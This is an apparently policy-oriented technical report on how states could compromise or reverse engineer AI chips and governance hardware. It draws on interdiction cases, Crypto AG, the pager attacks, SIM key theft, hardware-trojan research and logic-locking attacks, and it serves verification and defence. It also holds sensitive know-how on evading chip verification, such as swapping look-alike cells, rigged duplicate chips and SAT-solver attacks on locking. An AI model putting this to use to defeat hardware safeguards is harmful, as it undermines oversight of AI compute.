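Serial numbers can mislead too. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports an alleged scheme in which smugglers diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers and moved the serial-number stickers onto dummy machines. That would be over 6,000 servers at roughly $400,000 each, the value of those in Malaysia's October seizure. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Trackers in a few suspicious shipments can help convict a smuggler, but governments cannot use them to locate all the chips.

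### What interdiction requires

The agency first needs to know about the order, including the exact model, so that it can prepare an implant that fits. In both NSA cases the analysts had this information before the goods moved. The agency then has to get the goods from the carrier. That is easiest on its own territory or with a friendly customs service. A cooperative carrier would also help, but carriers have their own interests. Business Standard's *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling* describes a US investigation into whether a freight company helped to move Nvidia servers to China. The company says it is cooperating.

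Time is also short, because customers track their deliveries and ask questions when one is days late. Finally, the package must look untouched. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* quotes Greenwald as writing that the NSA repacked devices "with a factory seal", though the newsletter itself mentions only repackaging.

All this is feasible for a few valuable targets, and the 2007 TAO presentation describes the purpose of physical access as reaching "hard targets and isolated networks". It gets much harder for a fleet. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, 100,000 AI chips fill 12,500 servers. If each implant took half an hour to install, as engineers estimated for the GUNMAN typewriters, the installation alone would take 6,250 hours, or about three years' work for one technician. A state could easily find the staff. It would have far more trouble holding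 that many awaited servers without anyone noticing, and keeping the implants secret afterwards. If each altered machine has an independent chance $p$ of discovery, the chance that someone finds at least one among $n$ machines is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ were 0.1%, for illustration, the risk would be about 1% for ten machines and almost 100% for 12,500. One discovery can also expose the rest, as it did with the typewriters.

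### Equipment that crosses a border under an agreement

A host state would gain most from intercepting equipment that inspectors will later seal or guard. Suppose an agreement requires a monitoring device beside each group of chips, in a tamper-evident case that foreign inspectors install. If the device arrives as ordinary freight, the host state's customs officers have a legal reason to hold it, and engineers could alter it before the inspectors see it, so the inspectors would seal a compromised device. They could reduce this risk by carrying the devices themselves, or by comparing a unique seal on each one with a photograph from the factory, as one of Schneier's readers suggested for routers.

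Replacement chips keep creating similar openings for as long as the data centre operates. Signed identity checks and attestation can expose a swapped chip or altered firmware, but may not reveal a component added to the board next to the chip. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted by The Intercept, argued that governments should design their computers so that only the central processor has to be trustworthy and implants elsewhere on the board do no harm. That is another reason to put governance features inside the AI chip.

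The host state will want to inspect monitoring devices before it lets them in, since the NSA has put beacons in equipment bound for a foreign state's network. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist, told The Intercept that confirming a server is completely free of tampering would require destructive testing against a known good example, and that it is "difficult to impossible" to establish what a good example is.

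The supplier could send spare devices and let the host choose some at random to take apart. If a tenth of the devices had implants, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time, though the host's engineers would still have to recognise the implant. If only one device in 1,000 had an implant, a sample of the same size would include it about 3% of the time. Random inspection would therefore work well against tampering with a whole shipment but poorly against a single implant meant for a particular building.

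## Compromise of designers, manufacturers and key suppliers

An agency that intercepts shipments has to open and alter each machine, but if it can change the product before production ends, the factory makes the altered copies for it. A chip factory prints every chip of a given model from one set of masks, the templates that carry the circuit's pattern, so a change to the masks appears in every chip. The change costs about the same whether the factory makes 100 chips or 100,000. Weak encryption methods and altered firmware spread the same way, because the factory loads the same code into each device.

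This reach has drawbacks. Friendly buyers receive the compromised product too, and an expert who finds the flaw in one unit has found it in all of them. The attacker also needs influence over a company, often for years. Intelligence agencies have bought companies, set up their own, worked through existing ones, and sometimes stolen what they needed.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries while secretly belonging to intelligence agencies. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, became joint owners on 12 June 1970. The CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994 and sold the company's assets in 2018.

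The evidence for the Crypto AG operation is unusually good for a covert operation. The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. It draws on a 96-page internal CIA history and a German oral history, and officials in both countries did not dispute that these were genuine. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, also examines the CIA history and accepts it as authentic, though with some errors about Switzerland.

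The NSA designed the inner workings of the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto launched in 1967. It was supposed to generate an endless stream of random characters for scrambling messages. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, had realised that a circuit could appear to do this while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines didn't transmit their keys, and the NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the flaw could cut months of codebreaking to seconds. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto machines.

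The two agencies bought the company for about $5.75 million in 1970, and the CIA later paid $17 million for the German share. The owners always had Crypto make at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

Crypto's own engineers were the hardest people to fool. In 1977 the company fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the flaws in Syria's machines without permission. The engineers Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli later worked out that they could break one model by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch also designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break, and the factory had put it into 50 machines before executives noticed. The agencies responded by recruiting a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation discouraged the staff from arguing. They also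 decided that any flaw should escape the usual statistical tests and, if found, look like an ordinary mistake.

Customers did much worse than the engineers. Iran grew suspicious and arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, but resumed buying almost immediately after the affair. The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never buying from Crypto.

According to GPDel, Swiss intelligence learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto and began collecting the technical details it needed to break the weak machines itself. Other states that discover a built-in weakness can therefore exploit it too. The committee assumes that Crypto never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because those authorities could check and even influence the designs. It concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Only the very few countries that can make advanced AI chips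 could apply that rule to them.

### The pager operation

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

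The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting in Budapest. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies hid the link to Israel. Hungary's government said BAC had no factory in the country. Reuters reported that the explosive was inside the battery pack, and that the planners had created online shops and posts about the battery in case a buyer looked it up. Hezbollah put pagers through airport scanners and noticed nothing wrong.

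The Washington Post reported that the pager plan began in 2022 and the first sales pitch came in 2023, but The New York Times reported that small deliveries began in summer 2022. By either account, the pager operation took about two years. The Post also reported that the first altered walkie-talkies reached Lebanon in 2015 and that Israel used them for eavesdropping until the attack.

Press reports put the number of pagers at about 5,000, far more than the 16 typewriters in GUNMAN or the batches of 50 in the ANT catalog. Controlling the supplier made this scale possible. The alteration was much simpler than a change to a processor, so the case is better evidence of what a state can do with front companies than of its skill with chips.

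### Influence over companies and theft from them

The NSA has also tried to weaken products from companies that it doesn't own. The NSA's *Computer Network Operations SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a leaked budget request, describes a project that "actively engages the US and foreign IT industries" to influence the designs of commercial products, sometimes covertly, so that the agency could exploit them. The project cost $298.6 million in 2011 and had a budget of $275.4 million in 2012, and the NSA requested $254.9 million for 2013. The project had only about 140 staff, and its 2012 budget was nearly $2 million per person, so most of the money must have gone on something other than salaries, perhaps contractors or payments to companies.

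Journalists removed the examples of the project's work from the NSA document before publishing it. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-visited* (2016) later disclosed that the agency had targeted "the two leading encryption chips". In his 2022 doctoral thesis, Jacob Appelbaum wrote that the Snowden files list the American processor company Cavium as successfully "enabled". Nobody has published the page he refers to, and Marvell, which now owns Cavium, denies building back doors for any government. The budget is good evidence that the NSA tried to influence commercial designs, but it doesn't show how often companies cooperated or whether any particular chip was weak.

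Stealing a supplier's secrets can be easier than influencing the supplier. Gemalto, a Dutch company, made SIM cards, which identify phones to mobile networks. Each card holds its own secret key, and the network operator keeps a copy. An agency with the key can decrypt calls that it records over the air. *The Great SIM Heist* (Scahill and Begley, The Intercept, 2015) uses British documents from the Snowden files to describe how GCHQ and the NSA collected these keys in 2010. Analysts read the email of people at SIM manufacturers and phone companies, looking for files of keys sent from one to the other. In one two-week period, they got about 85,000 keys from six email accounts.

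After investigating for a few days, Gemalto said that the two agencies had probably attacked it, but had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that by 2010 it was sending most keys to customers through a more secure system. The company had a commercial interest in these conclusions, and outside experts doubted that it could have established so much so quickly.

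Each Gemalto card had its own secret key, but the agencies got round this by looking for lists of the keys. An AI chip would have the same weakness if its manufacturer generated the private keys and kept copies. If each chip generates its own key and never releases it, there is no list to steal, but security then depends on the chip's random number generator.

### The disputed Supermicro reports

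In October 2018, Robertson and Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If the story is true, a state has put hardware implants into servers on the production line.

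Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, whom Bloomberg had quoted as an expert on implants, said publicly that he was uneasy because the story closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to a reporter.

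Bloomberg stood by its reporting. In February 2021 it published *The Long Hack*, which added allegations about malicious firmware in Supermicro products. The article drew on accounts from more than 50 people, a few of them named. Supermicro rejected that report too.

Nobody has published a specimen of the alleged chip or a laboratory analysis of an altered board. That is hard to explain if dozens of companies received altered boards, since at least one company would probably have kept one. Some of the firmware allegations may still be true, because an update can erase the evidence of malicious code. But the reports are too weak to support any estimate of what China can do.

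### Hardware trojans

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a state putting a hardware trojan (a malicious change to the circuit itself) into a commercial chip. Two research teams have shown how small such a change could be.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes how to sabotage a chip by changing only the doping of its transistors, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The wiring and the shapes of the transistors stay the same. One example is a way to weaken the random number generator in an Intel processor so that its 128-bit outputs have only 32 bits of real randomness. An attacker would then have about 4 billion possibilities to try instead of $2^{128}$, but the generator would still pass its built-in test and standard statistical tests. The team worked from the published design and did not manufacture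 an altered processor.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, manufactured a simple processor containing a malicious analog circuit as small as a single logic gate. The circuit stored a little charge each time a chosen wire switched, and when it had stored enough, it gave the running program full privileges. Ordinary programs did not set it off, so normal testing would probably miss it. The team assumed an attacker inside the factory.

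The obvious way to look for trojans is to photograph a chip under an electron microscope and compare it with its design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes how Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested this on four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations (a smaller number generally means a newer process). They couldn't alter finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files and the others searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

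The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks designers use to build logic. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The team hoped that cleaner images and better software would solve the problem.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and found a problem that cleaner images alone won't fix. They compared cells by their vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. If two cells have $n_1$ and $n_2$ vias, and $m$ of these line up, counting both cells, their similarity is

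$$s=\frac{m}{n_1+n_2}$$

Cells with identical patterns score 1. In each of the four chips they compared cells of equal width that perform different functions.

| Chip generation | Changes Puschner's team missed | Average similarity | Pairs scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the near-identical pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. Someone with access to the design files on their way to the factory could swap one for the other without moving any wires. Dorschel and colleagues made two such swaps in the 28 nm design of a small open-source processor and three in a 65 nm version, but manufactured neither. In both altered designs, the processor treated every program as fully privileged, which would let an attacker bypass secure boot.

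Their comparison method found every change in Puschner's original test, though it raised more false alarms on the 65 nm chip. It still cannot distinguish cells with identical patterns. Designers can leave such cells out of the chip, so that an attacker who swaps one in creates a visible difference. Excluding the nine such cell types at 28 nm increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%.

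These results come from one cell library per generation, and the newest is much older than the H100's process. Dorschel and colleagues expect worse results on newer chips but haven't tested any. The H100's size is also a problem, since it has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari. If it had, for illustration, a billion standard cells, Puschner's false-alarm rate of about one in 3,000 would produce roughly 330,000 alarms for people to check. A security module with 300,000 cells would produce about 100, which is manageable.

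### When a state makes its own AI chips

An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably have to cover both American chips from Nvidia and Chinese chips from companies such as Huawei. Each government would then operate chips from companies it can pressure, so it could arrange for the governance feature to fail when it wanted. The trojan research above mostly assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers the harder case in which the designer is dishonest too.

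A state that controls a chip's designer may not need a trojan, because the designer normally signs the chip's firmware. The state can have the designer sign a version that reports false figures, and secure boot will accept it. The state could also keep copies of the chips' private keys and use them to forge reports. GCHQ and the NSA tried to get copies of SIM card keys. The designer could also understate the chip's speed, so that inspectors who estimate computation from running time get too low a number.

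One response is to share the design with the other side's engineers, who would look for hidden functions and weak algorithms, much as Caflisch and Spoerndli did at Crypto. They would be more likely to find these if the governance feature were a small, separate module, preferably based on an open-source design that outsiders had already studied. They could also insist that the module contain no look-alike cells.

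Reviewers can miss a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, as Crypto's owners intended theirs to. If they find one, they may struggle to prove it was deliberate, though they can still demand a correction. They could also approve a sound module that does nothing useful in the finished chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy, so reviewers would have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip. Companies will resist disclosing that much, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

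Above all, reviewing the design files can't show that the factory built what they describe. Destructive sampling is meant to check this. Inspectors choose chips at random, take them apart, image them to recover the circuit, and compare it with the approved design. Rerunning the design software and comparing the output is a poor substitute, because the software may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and give a different result each time.

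Sampling misses different problems. It can't find a flaw in the approved design, because the chip will match the design files. Ordinary imaging may also miss doping changes and swaps between look-alike cells. Some microscope techniques reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip. Imaging is more likely to reveal an added circuit like A2's, even if it is tiny. Copies of keys in a government's files leave no trace on the chip, so inspectors would need to see how the keys were generated or require the chips to generate their own.

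A state could also follow Crypto's example and make two versions of a chip, an unmodified one for inspectors and a rigged one for itself. Inspectors should therefore take their samples from working data centres instead of accepting them from the factory. As with monitoring devices, if a tenth of the chips are rigged, a sample of about 30 has a 95% chance of including one. If only 1,000 of a state's 100,000 chips were rigged, inspectors would need to destroy about 300 for the same chance. A state needs many rigged chips to hide a large training run, which makes it easier for inspectors to find one.

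Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by imaging only the security module and examining different layers on separate copies of the chip in parallel, which requires more equipment and more chips. They still list a reliable method for matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem.

If neither check is convincing, the verifying side could rely less on the AI chip and monitor it with separate devices from suppliers it trusts. It could run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers, which would expose a back door unless the suppliers had coordinated.

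## How a chip is reverse engineered, and how long it takes

Inspectors can compare a sampled chip with an approved design. A host state that takes apart a foreign AI chip has no design files unless it has stolen them, so its engineers must work out the circuit from the silicon. They may not need much of it, depending on their goal. A company needs nearly the whole design to copy a chip, but a state can get around a licence check with one usable flaw in the small part of the chip that performs it, so a time estimate for one job is almost useless for the other.

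*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviews 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering from more than two decades. Of these, 87 deal with recovering a netlist from an ordinary chip, 77 with analysing netlists, and 23 with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that load their circuit from a configuration file each time they start.

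### From the package to the netlist

Technicians first remove the chip's package, using acid for plastic and milling for metal lids, to expose the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. They often destroy one specimen by cutting across it to measure its layers and identify the materials. Then they strip another specimen layer by layer, using polishing, chemicals or ion beams. This takes a well-equipped laboratory and very experienced people, because the surface has to stay flat. If it tilts slightly, one side of the chip loses part of the next layer while the other side still has residue on it. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) notes that a single scratch from dust can ruin a specimen. Nobody can put a layer back, so a perfect result takes several copies of the chip, which a host state with thousands of them can easily spare.

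The operator then images each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, because the features of a modern chip are too small for an optical microscope to resolve. Each picture covers only a small area, so the operator takes a grid of overlapping pictures. The right settings differ between microscopes, even for the same layer of the same chip. Poor settings, dust and leftover material blur or hide parts of the circuit.

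Next, software joins the pictures of each layer into one large image and aligns the layers. This needs ordinary computers and some programming skill. A small misalignment can make a wire that crosses the border between two pictures seem to end there or run into a neighbouring wire.

In the fourth stage, software marks the wires, vias and transistors in the joined images. The same standard cells recur all over a chip, so an analyst can work out each type's function once and let the software find the other copies. The software makes mistakes on thin or closely spaced wires, and if it was tuned on one chip it tends to do badly on the next, because the shapes and materials differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect fully automatic recognition to remain unrealistic, so people will have to keep correcting the output.

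Finally, software follows the marked wires from cell to cell and writes out the netlist. Any uncorrected mistake from an earlier step becomes an electrical error, since a missed via breaks a connection and a false one joins two signals. At an illustrative rate of one misread cell in 10,000, a security module of 300,000 cells would have about 30 errors, which an analyst could track down, while a chip with a billion cells would have about 100,000. *REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2023) reports that experienced specialists reliably extract netlists with only a few mistakes, and often correct those during later analysis.

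### From the netlist to an explanation

A raw netlist has no names, comments or boundaries between functions. An operation that the designer wrote as "add A to B" appears as dozens of unlabelled gates, with no record of the order of the digits in A and B. The design software also merges neighbouring functions to save space.

Analysts start by grouping gates that seem to belong together, for example because they share a control signal. They then compare each group with a library of known circuits to find components such as adders and counters, and can use a mathematical solver to prove a match. Next they work out the order of operations, and finally the purpose of the whole design. This work doesn't require a laboratory, because software such as HAL, the open-source framework in *Highway to HAL* (2019), runs on ordinary computers. However, most published methods assume a netlist without errors,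 and a netlist built from microscope images will have some.

People are the scarce resource at this point. Becker and colleagues describe a 14-week course that gave students with relevant background enough skill for realistic exercises, but only nine students took part in the resulting study. They also say that professionals are largely unavailable for research. A state could therefore train junior analysts within months but would still need experienced people to lead them.

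In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) give an unusually complete account of the analysis. Their target was an FPGA, called Maggie in Apple's firmware, from the 2016 iPhone 7. Its configuration file came unencrypted with the phone's publicly available firmware, so they didn't need a microscope. They converted the file into a netlist of 5,046 gates and similar elements, and later repaired by hand 36 connections that were missing an end.

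Using automatic and manual methods, they assigned 83% of the gates to recognisable structures. They could not work out the control logic, which determines what the rest of the circuit does and when. Published methods rely on this logic forming small, separate clusters, but most of Maggie's netlist was a single connected cluster of more than 5,000 gates. So they placed a small circuit board between the chip and the phone to record real signals, then replayed the signals in a simulation of the netlist. This let them watch what the circuit did without understanding every state it could reach.

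The result was a short program that reproduced Maggie's output. The team already knew from leaked schematics, Apple's firmware and patents that the chip controls the vibration that imitates a button press, but not how. They had no expertise in signal processing, so they gave the program to someone who did, and learned that the chip uses sensor feedback to keep the vibration close to the intended movement. They recovered the full algorithm, including its exact numerical settings.

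Maggie is tiny compared with AI chips. Even if only a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors formed logic gates, at four transistors per gate, the H100 would have 2 billion gates, about 400,000 times as many as Maggie. But if a team already had the H100's netlist and needed to understand only a few thousand of its gates, the part it had to analyze would be about the size of Maggie's entire netlist.

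### What public research has handled

Software can do many of the steps up to the netlist and much of the work of grouping and identifying gates. People still prepare the specimens, correct the images, check the groupings and interpret the result, and no public tool covers the whole process from images to an explanation of the design. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on the early parts of netlist analysis, although vulnerability discovery needs the later ones.

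They also tried to reproduce the published results. Only 31 of the 187 papers offered public data or software, in 30 packages because two papers shared one. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each package before declaring a failure. They reproduced the key results of seven papers, 4% of the total. The other 96% aren't necessarily wrong, since most papers published nothing to test and most failures came from missing data. The iPhone paper is among the seven, though Klix is an author of both that paper and the one reporting these tests.

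The chips in the papers are also old. Forty papers on recovering netlists from ordinary chips after the early generations state the chip's generation, and nearly all of these chips fall between 180 nm and 28 nm, generations that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers deal with FinFETs, the upright transistors that chipmakers adopted around 2012 and that the H100 uses, and none deals with the type of transistor that followed around 2022.

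These gaps are weaker evidence about states than about universities. Karadağ and colleagues found public data or software for 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry ties, compared with 19% of the rest. So the groups most likely to have the best equipment share the least. Export controls and trade secrets also discourage publication. Klix and colleagues say the cost of extracting a netlist from a modern chip deters all but the most resourceful attackers, such as the nation-states this report is about.

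### Measured times, and what they imply for an H100

Published figures for how long reverse engineering takes are rare. Fyrbiak and colleagues called measuring the effort an unsolved problem, partly because so much depends on the analyst. The most useful figures come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for deliberate differences between four chips and their design files.

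| Chip generation | Area imaged | Microscope time | Microscope hours per mm² | Computer analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 16.3 | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 12.4 | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 50.4 | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 37.4 | 4 hours |

These times are for a single layer, and for comparison with a known design. Recovering a netlist would mean imaging every layer that carries wiring and doing far more analysis. The 40 nm chip took longer than the 28 nm one, so the settings evidently mattered as well as the generation. Still, the figures allow a rough calculation. If a chip has an area $A$ and $L$ layers, each square millimetre of a layer takes $r$ hours, and the laboratory has $M$ microscopes, the imaging takes

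$$T=\frac{A\,L\,r}{M}$$

The H100's die measures about 814 mm². At the 28 nm rate of 37.4 hours per mm², one microscope running day and night would need about 3.5 years to image one layer and 52 years to image 15. The H100 has finer features than a 28 nm chip. If imaging them required pixels half as wide, there would be four times as many pixels, and the 15 layers would take about 208 years with one microscope or 21 years with ten.

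Imaging one square millimetre of the same chip would take 94 days with one microscope and a little over nine days with ten. A security module probably needs less area than that, because an average square millimetre of an H100 holds nearly 100 million transistors. All these numbers are crude. They are based on a university's microscope settings, which don't show how fast the best commercial instruments are, and they leave out specimen preparation, failed attempts and analysis. The more useful result is that the whole chip would take about 800 times as long as one square millimetre, whatever the speed of the microscope.

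The whole-chip figure also overstates how long it would take to recover the whole design. Much of an H100 consists of copies of the same processing unit and regular blocks of memory, so an engineer could image one copy and skip the others.

Cost is even harder to estimate than time. Karadağ and colleagues refer to multi-million-dollar equipment for preparation and imaging. For a state, that is a small sum compared with the price of a large AI data centre, and the same equipment can be used on many chips. Several years of salaries could easily cost more than the microscopes.

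### One flaw or the whole design

The engineers first have to find the part they want. *Analytical Cost Metrics* (2018) points out that marking out a chip's main blocks is much easier than recovering its gates, and quick, coarse images may be enough to distinguish memory from logic. Knowing the right region also saves laboratory work because, as Fyrbiak and colleagues explain, technicians then need to keep only a small area flat and can ignore damage elsewhere.

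Analysts can recognise some security functions in a netlist by their structure. Common encryption methods repeat the same steps many times, which leaves a regular pattern in the gates. Karadağ and colleagues describe a tool by Leander and colleagues that uses this pattern to find encryption circuits. Its key results are among the seven sets that Karadağ's team could reproduce. An AI chip that signs reports or checks signed licences must contain cryptographic circuits, though not necessarily of the kind this tool recognises. Once analysts have found these circuits, they can follow the wires to the logic that acts on their output.

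This shortcut is not enough if parts of the licence check run as firmware, because the netlist shows a small processor but not the code, which the analysts also need. The designer can also make the shortcut less useful by spreading a governance feature through the whole chip, as in the proposal for thousands of small off-switches. That would remove most of the attacker's 800-to-1 advantage, unless all the switches depend on one signal that the attacker can find.

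The two jobs also differ in how certain they are to succeed. Fyrbiak and colleagues argue that reverse engineering always works with enough resources, so the only question is how long it takes. That is reasonable for recovering a design, because the circuit is physically present in the silicon, but the design may have no flaw to find. A team could spend six months fully understanding a well-designed licence check and learn only that it has no logical mistake to exploit. The team would then have to steal a key or physically interfere with the chip, and the netlist would mainly help by showing where to interfere.

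The manufacturer can't know in advance which of these outcomes the attacker will get. The attacker needs only one mistake in the check, so the manufacturer has to get every part of it right. A mistake in the circuit itself is present in every chip of that model, and new firmware can sometimes work around it but can't remove it.

### Scoring attacks with CRESS

In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) propose a score for comparing attacks that need different amounts of reverse engineering. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines exploitability (how easy the attack is) with impact (how much harm it does). To set the numbers, they interviewed 21 specialists, including themselves, and discarded two interviews because of misunderstandings.

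Exploitability depends on five questions. Each answer has a value $V_i$ between 0 and 1, where a higher value means a more severe attack, and each question has a weight $w_i$. The exploitability $E$ is a weighted geometric mean:

$$E=\left(\prod_i V_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i}$$

The impact $I$ covers five kinds of harm, such as the loss of secrets or of control over the device. Its formula is similar, but multiplies the values of $1-V_j$ and subtracts the result from 1, so that one serious harm is enough to raise it:

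$$I=1-\left(\prod_j (1-V_j)^{w_j}\right)^{1/\sum_j w_j}$$

The total score is

$$10\times\frac{0.65\,R\,s(E)+0.84\times 1.111\,I}{1.49},\qquad s(E)=\frac{1.0071}{1+e^{-20(E-0.6372)}}$$

where $R$ is 0.63 if a countermeasure exists and 1 if none does. The function $s$ exaggerates differences between middling values of $E$, so that a harder attack gets a noticeably lower score.

In their most severe scenario, someone reads secret keys out of a chip's unprotected permanent memory with an electron microscope. The answers on exploitability are:

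| Question | Answer | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The end user | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| How much must they recover? | Separate images, not yet joined | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| What do they know about the chip? | Nothing; the design is closed | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| How hard is the attack itself? | Medium; an ordinary laboratory can do it | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Do they need access to the supply chain? | No | 0.93 | 0.69 |

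These give an $E$ of 0.76, which $s$ raises to 0.93. The attacker gains full control of the device and learns a little about its design, so $I$ is 0.78. Countermeasures such as encrypting the memory exist, so $R$ is 0.63. The total is about 7.4, and the paper reports 7.36.

The second row of the table has a large effect on the total. If the same attack required a complete understanding of the circuit, the row's value would fall from 0.62 to 0.07 and the total from 7.4 to about 5.0. The specialists evidently consider an attack much more dangerous if it can skip most of the work.

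Another scenario, which scores 4.42, comes from a published experiment in which researchers set out to disturb an encryption circuit with a laser. They took one chip apart and used software to find its flip-flops, the cells that store single bits, then aimed the laser at the same places on a second, intact chip. Knowing these locations and the circuit's timing cut the duration of the attack by a factor of several hundred, and the researchers did not need a netlist of the whole chip.

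CRESS scores reflect specialists' judgment of severity and can't be converted into weeks or dollars. The 7.36 score is also for a chip assumed to be badly protected, whereas Hepp and colleagues say that industry always protects memory used for security. The score is most useful for showing which weaknesses a designer should remove first.

### Camouflaged gates and logic locking

Designers can try to make the netlist misleading. *Digital IP Protection Using Threshold Voltage Control* (2016) distinguishes defences that hide a circuit's function from those that leave it visible. Camouflaged gates and logic locking are the best-known ways to hide it.

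A camouflaged gate looks the same under a microscope whichever of several functions it performs. The difference may lie in the doping of its transistors or in dummy connections. If a circuit has 100 such gates and each could perform any of three functions, there are $3^{100}$ possible circuits, or about $5\times10^{47}$. The look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found at 28 nm create similar ambiguity by accident.

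Logic locking adds extra gates that make the circuit work properly only with the right secret key. The manufacturer loads the key after production, so a factory that has the complete layout still doesn't know exactly how the circuit behaves. This protects well against a dishonest factory but less well against a host state, which has thousands of working chips with the key already inside.

A working chip is what makes the standard attack on both defences possible. The analyst treats the unknown functions or key bits as one unknown value $k$, so that the circuit's output for an input $x$ is $C(x,k)$. A program called a SAT solver, which finds solutions to large logical puzzles, looks for an input on which two candidate values disagree:

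$$C(x,k_1)\neq C(x,k_2)$$

The analyst feeds that input to the working chip and discards every candidate that predicts the wrong output. One test can eliminate an enormous number of candidates, so the attack doesn't have to try the $5\times10^{47}$ possibilities one at a time. When the solver can't find another input that would make the remaining candidates produce different outputs, they all behave identically, and the analyst can use any of them.

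Designers have responded with circuits on which each test rules out only a few candidate keys, but a wrong key then tends to cause very few wrong outputs, so the lock protects less. They can also restrict the test connections an analyst would use to set inputs and read outputs. The attacker may instead try to extract the stored key, or look for the hidden doping directly. Hepp and colleagues mention passive voltage contrast, a microscope technique that can reveal altered doping on a stripped chip.

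The formula has a single value for all types of countermeasure because the specialists in the CRESS interviews saw no significant difference between them. Obfuscation seems to delay analysts rather than stop them, though the length of the delay is uncertain. Analysts also learn from each scheme they break, as Fyrbiak and colleagues point out, so a technique that delays them by months on one generation of chips may delay them by only weeks on the next.

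These defences also obstruct inspectors, which is a further problem for on-chip governance. A government that wants to confirm that a foreign chip contains no hidden functions will not be reassured by gates whose purpose it can't see. Some verification proposals require the two sides to share the design of the security module. The host state then has the netlist from the start, so camouflage in that module is pointless, and the module has to be secure even against people who know exactly how it works.

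### Machine learning

Machine learning has helped most with analysing the images. Neural networks now mark wires and cells on every layer, but they need many labelled examples, and labelling chip images by hand is slow. Researchers have tried to avoid hand labelling by generating artificial images from layout files and by adapting Meta's general-purpose image model SAM. More recently, including in papers from 2025, they have tried to train networks on unlabelled images. Karadağ and colleagues reproduced the key results of one such paper but still consider recognition across different chips an unsolved problem.

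The usual tool for analysing netlists is a graph neural network, which treats gates as points and wires as the lines between them. After training on labelled circuits, it predicts whether an unfamiliar gate belongs to an adder, a multiplier or something else. Papers from 2025 still use graph neural networks, and also use a network of the same type as BERT, an early language model, to work out which bits belong to the same number. Analysts would otherwise do this tedious work by hand or with cruder rules.

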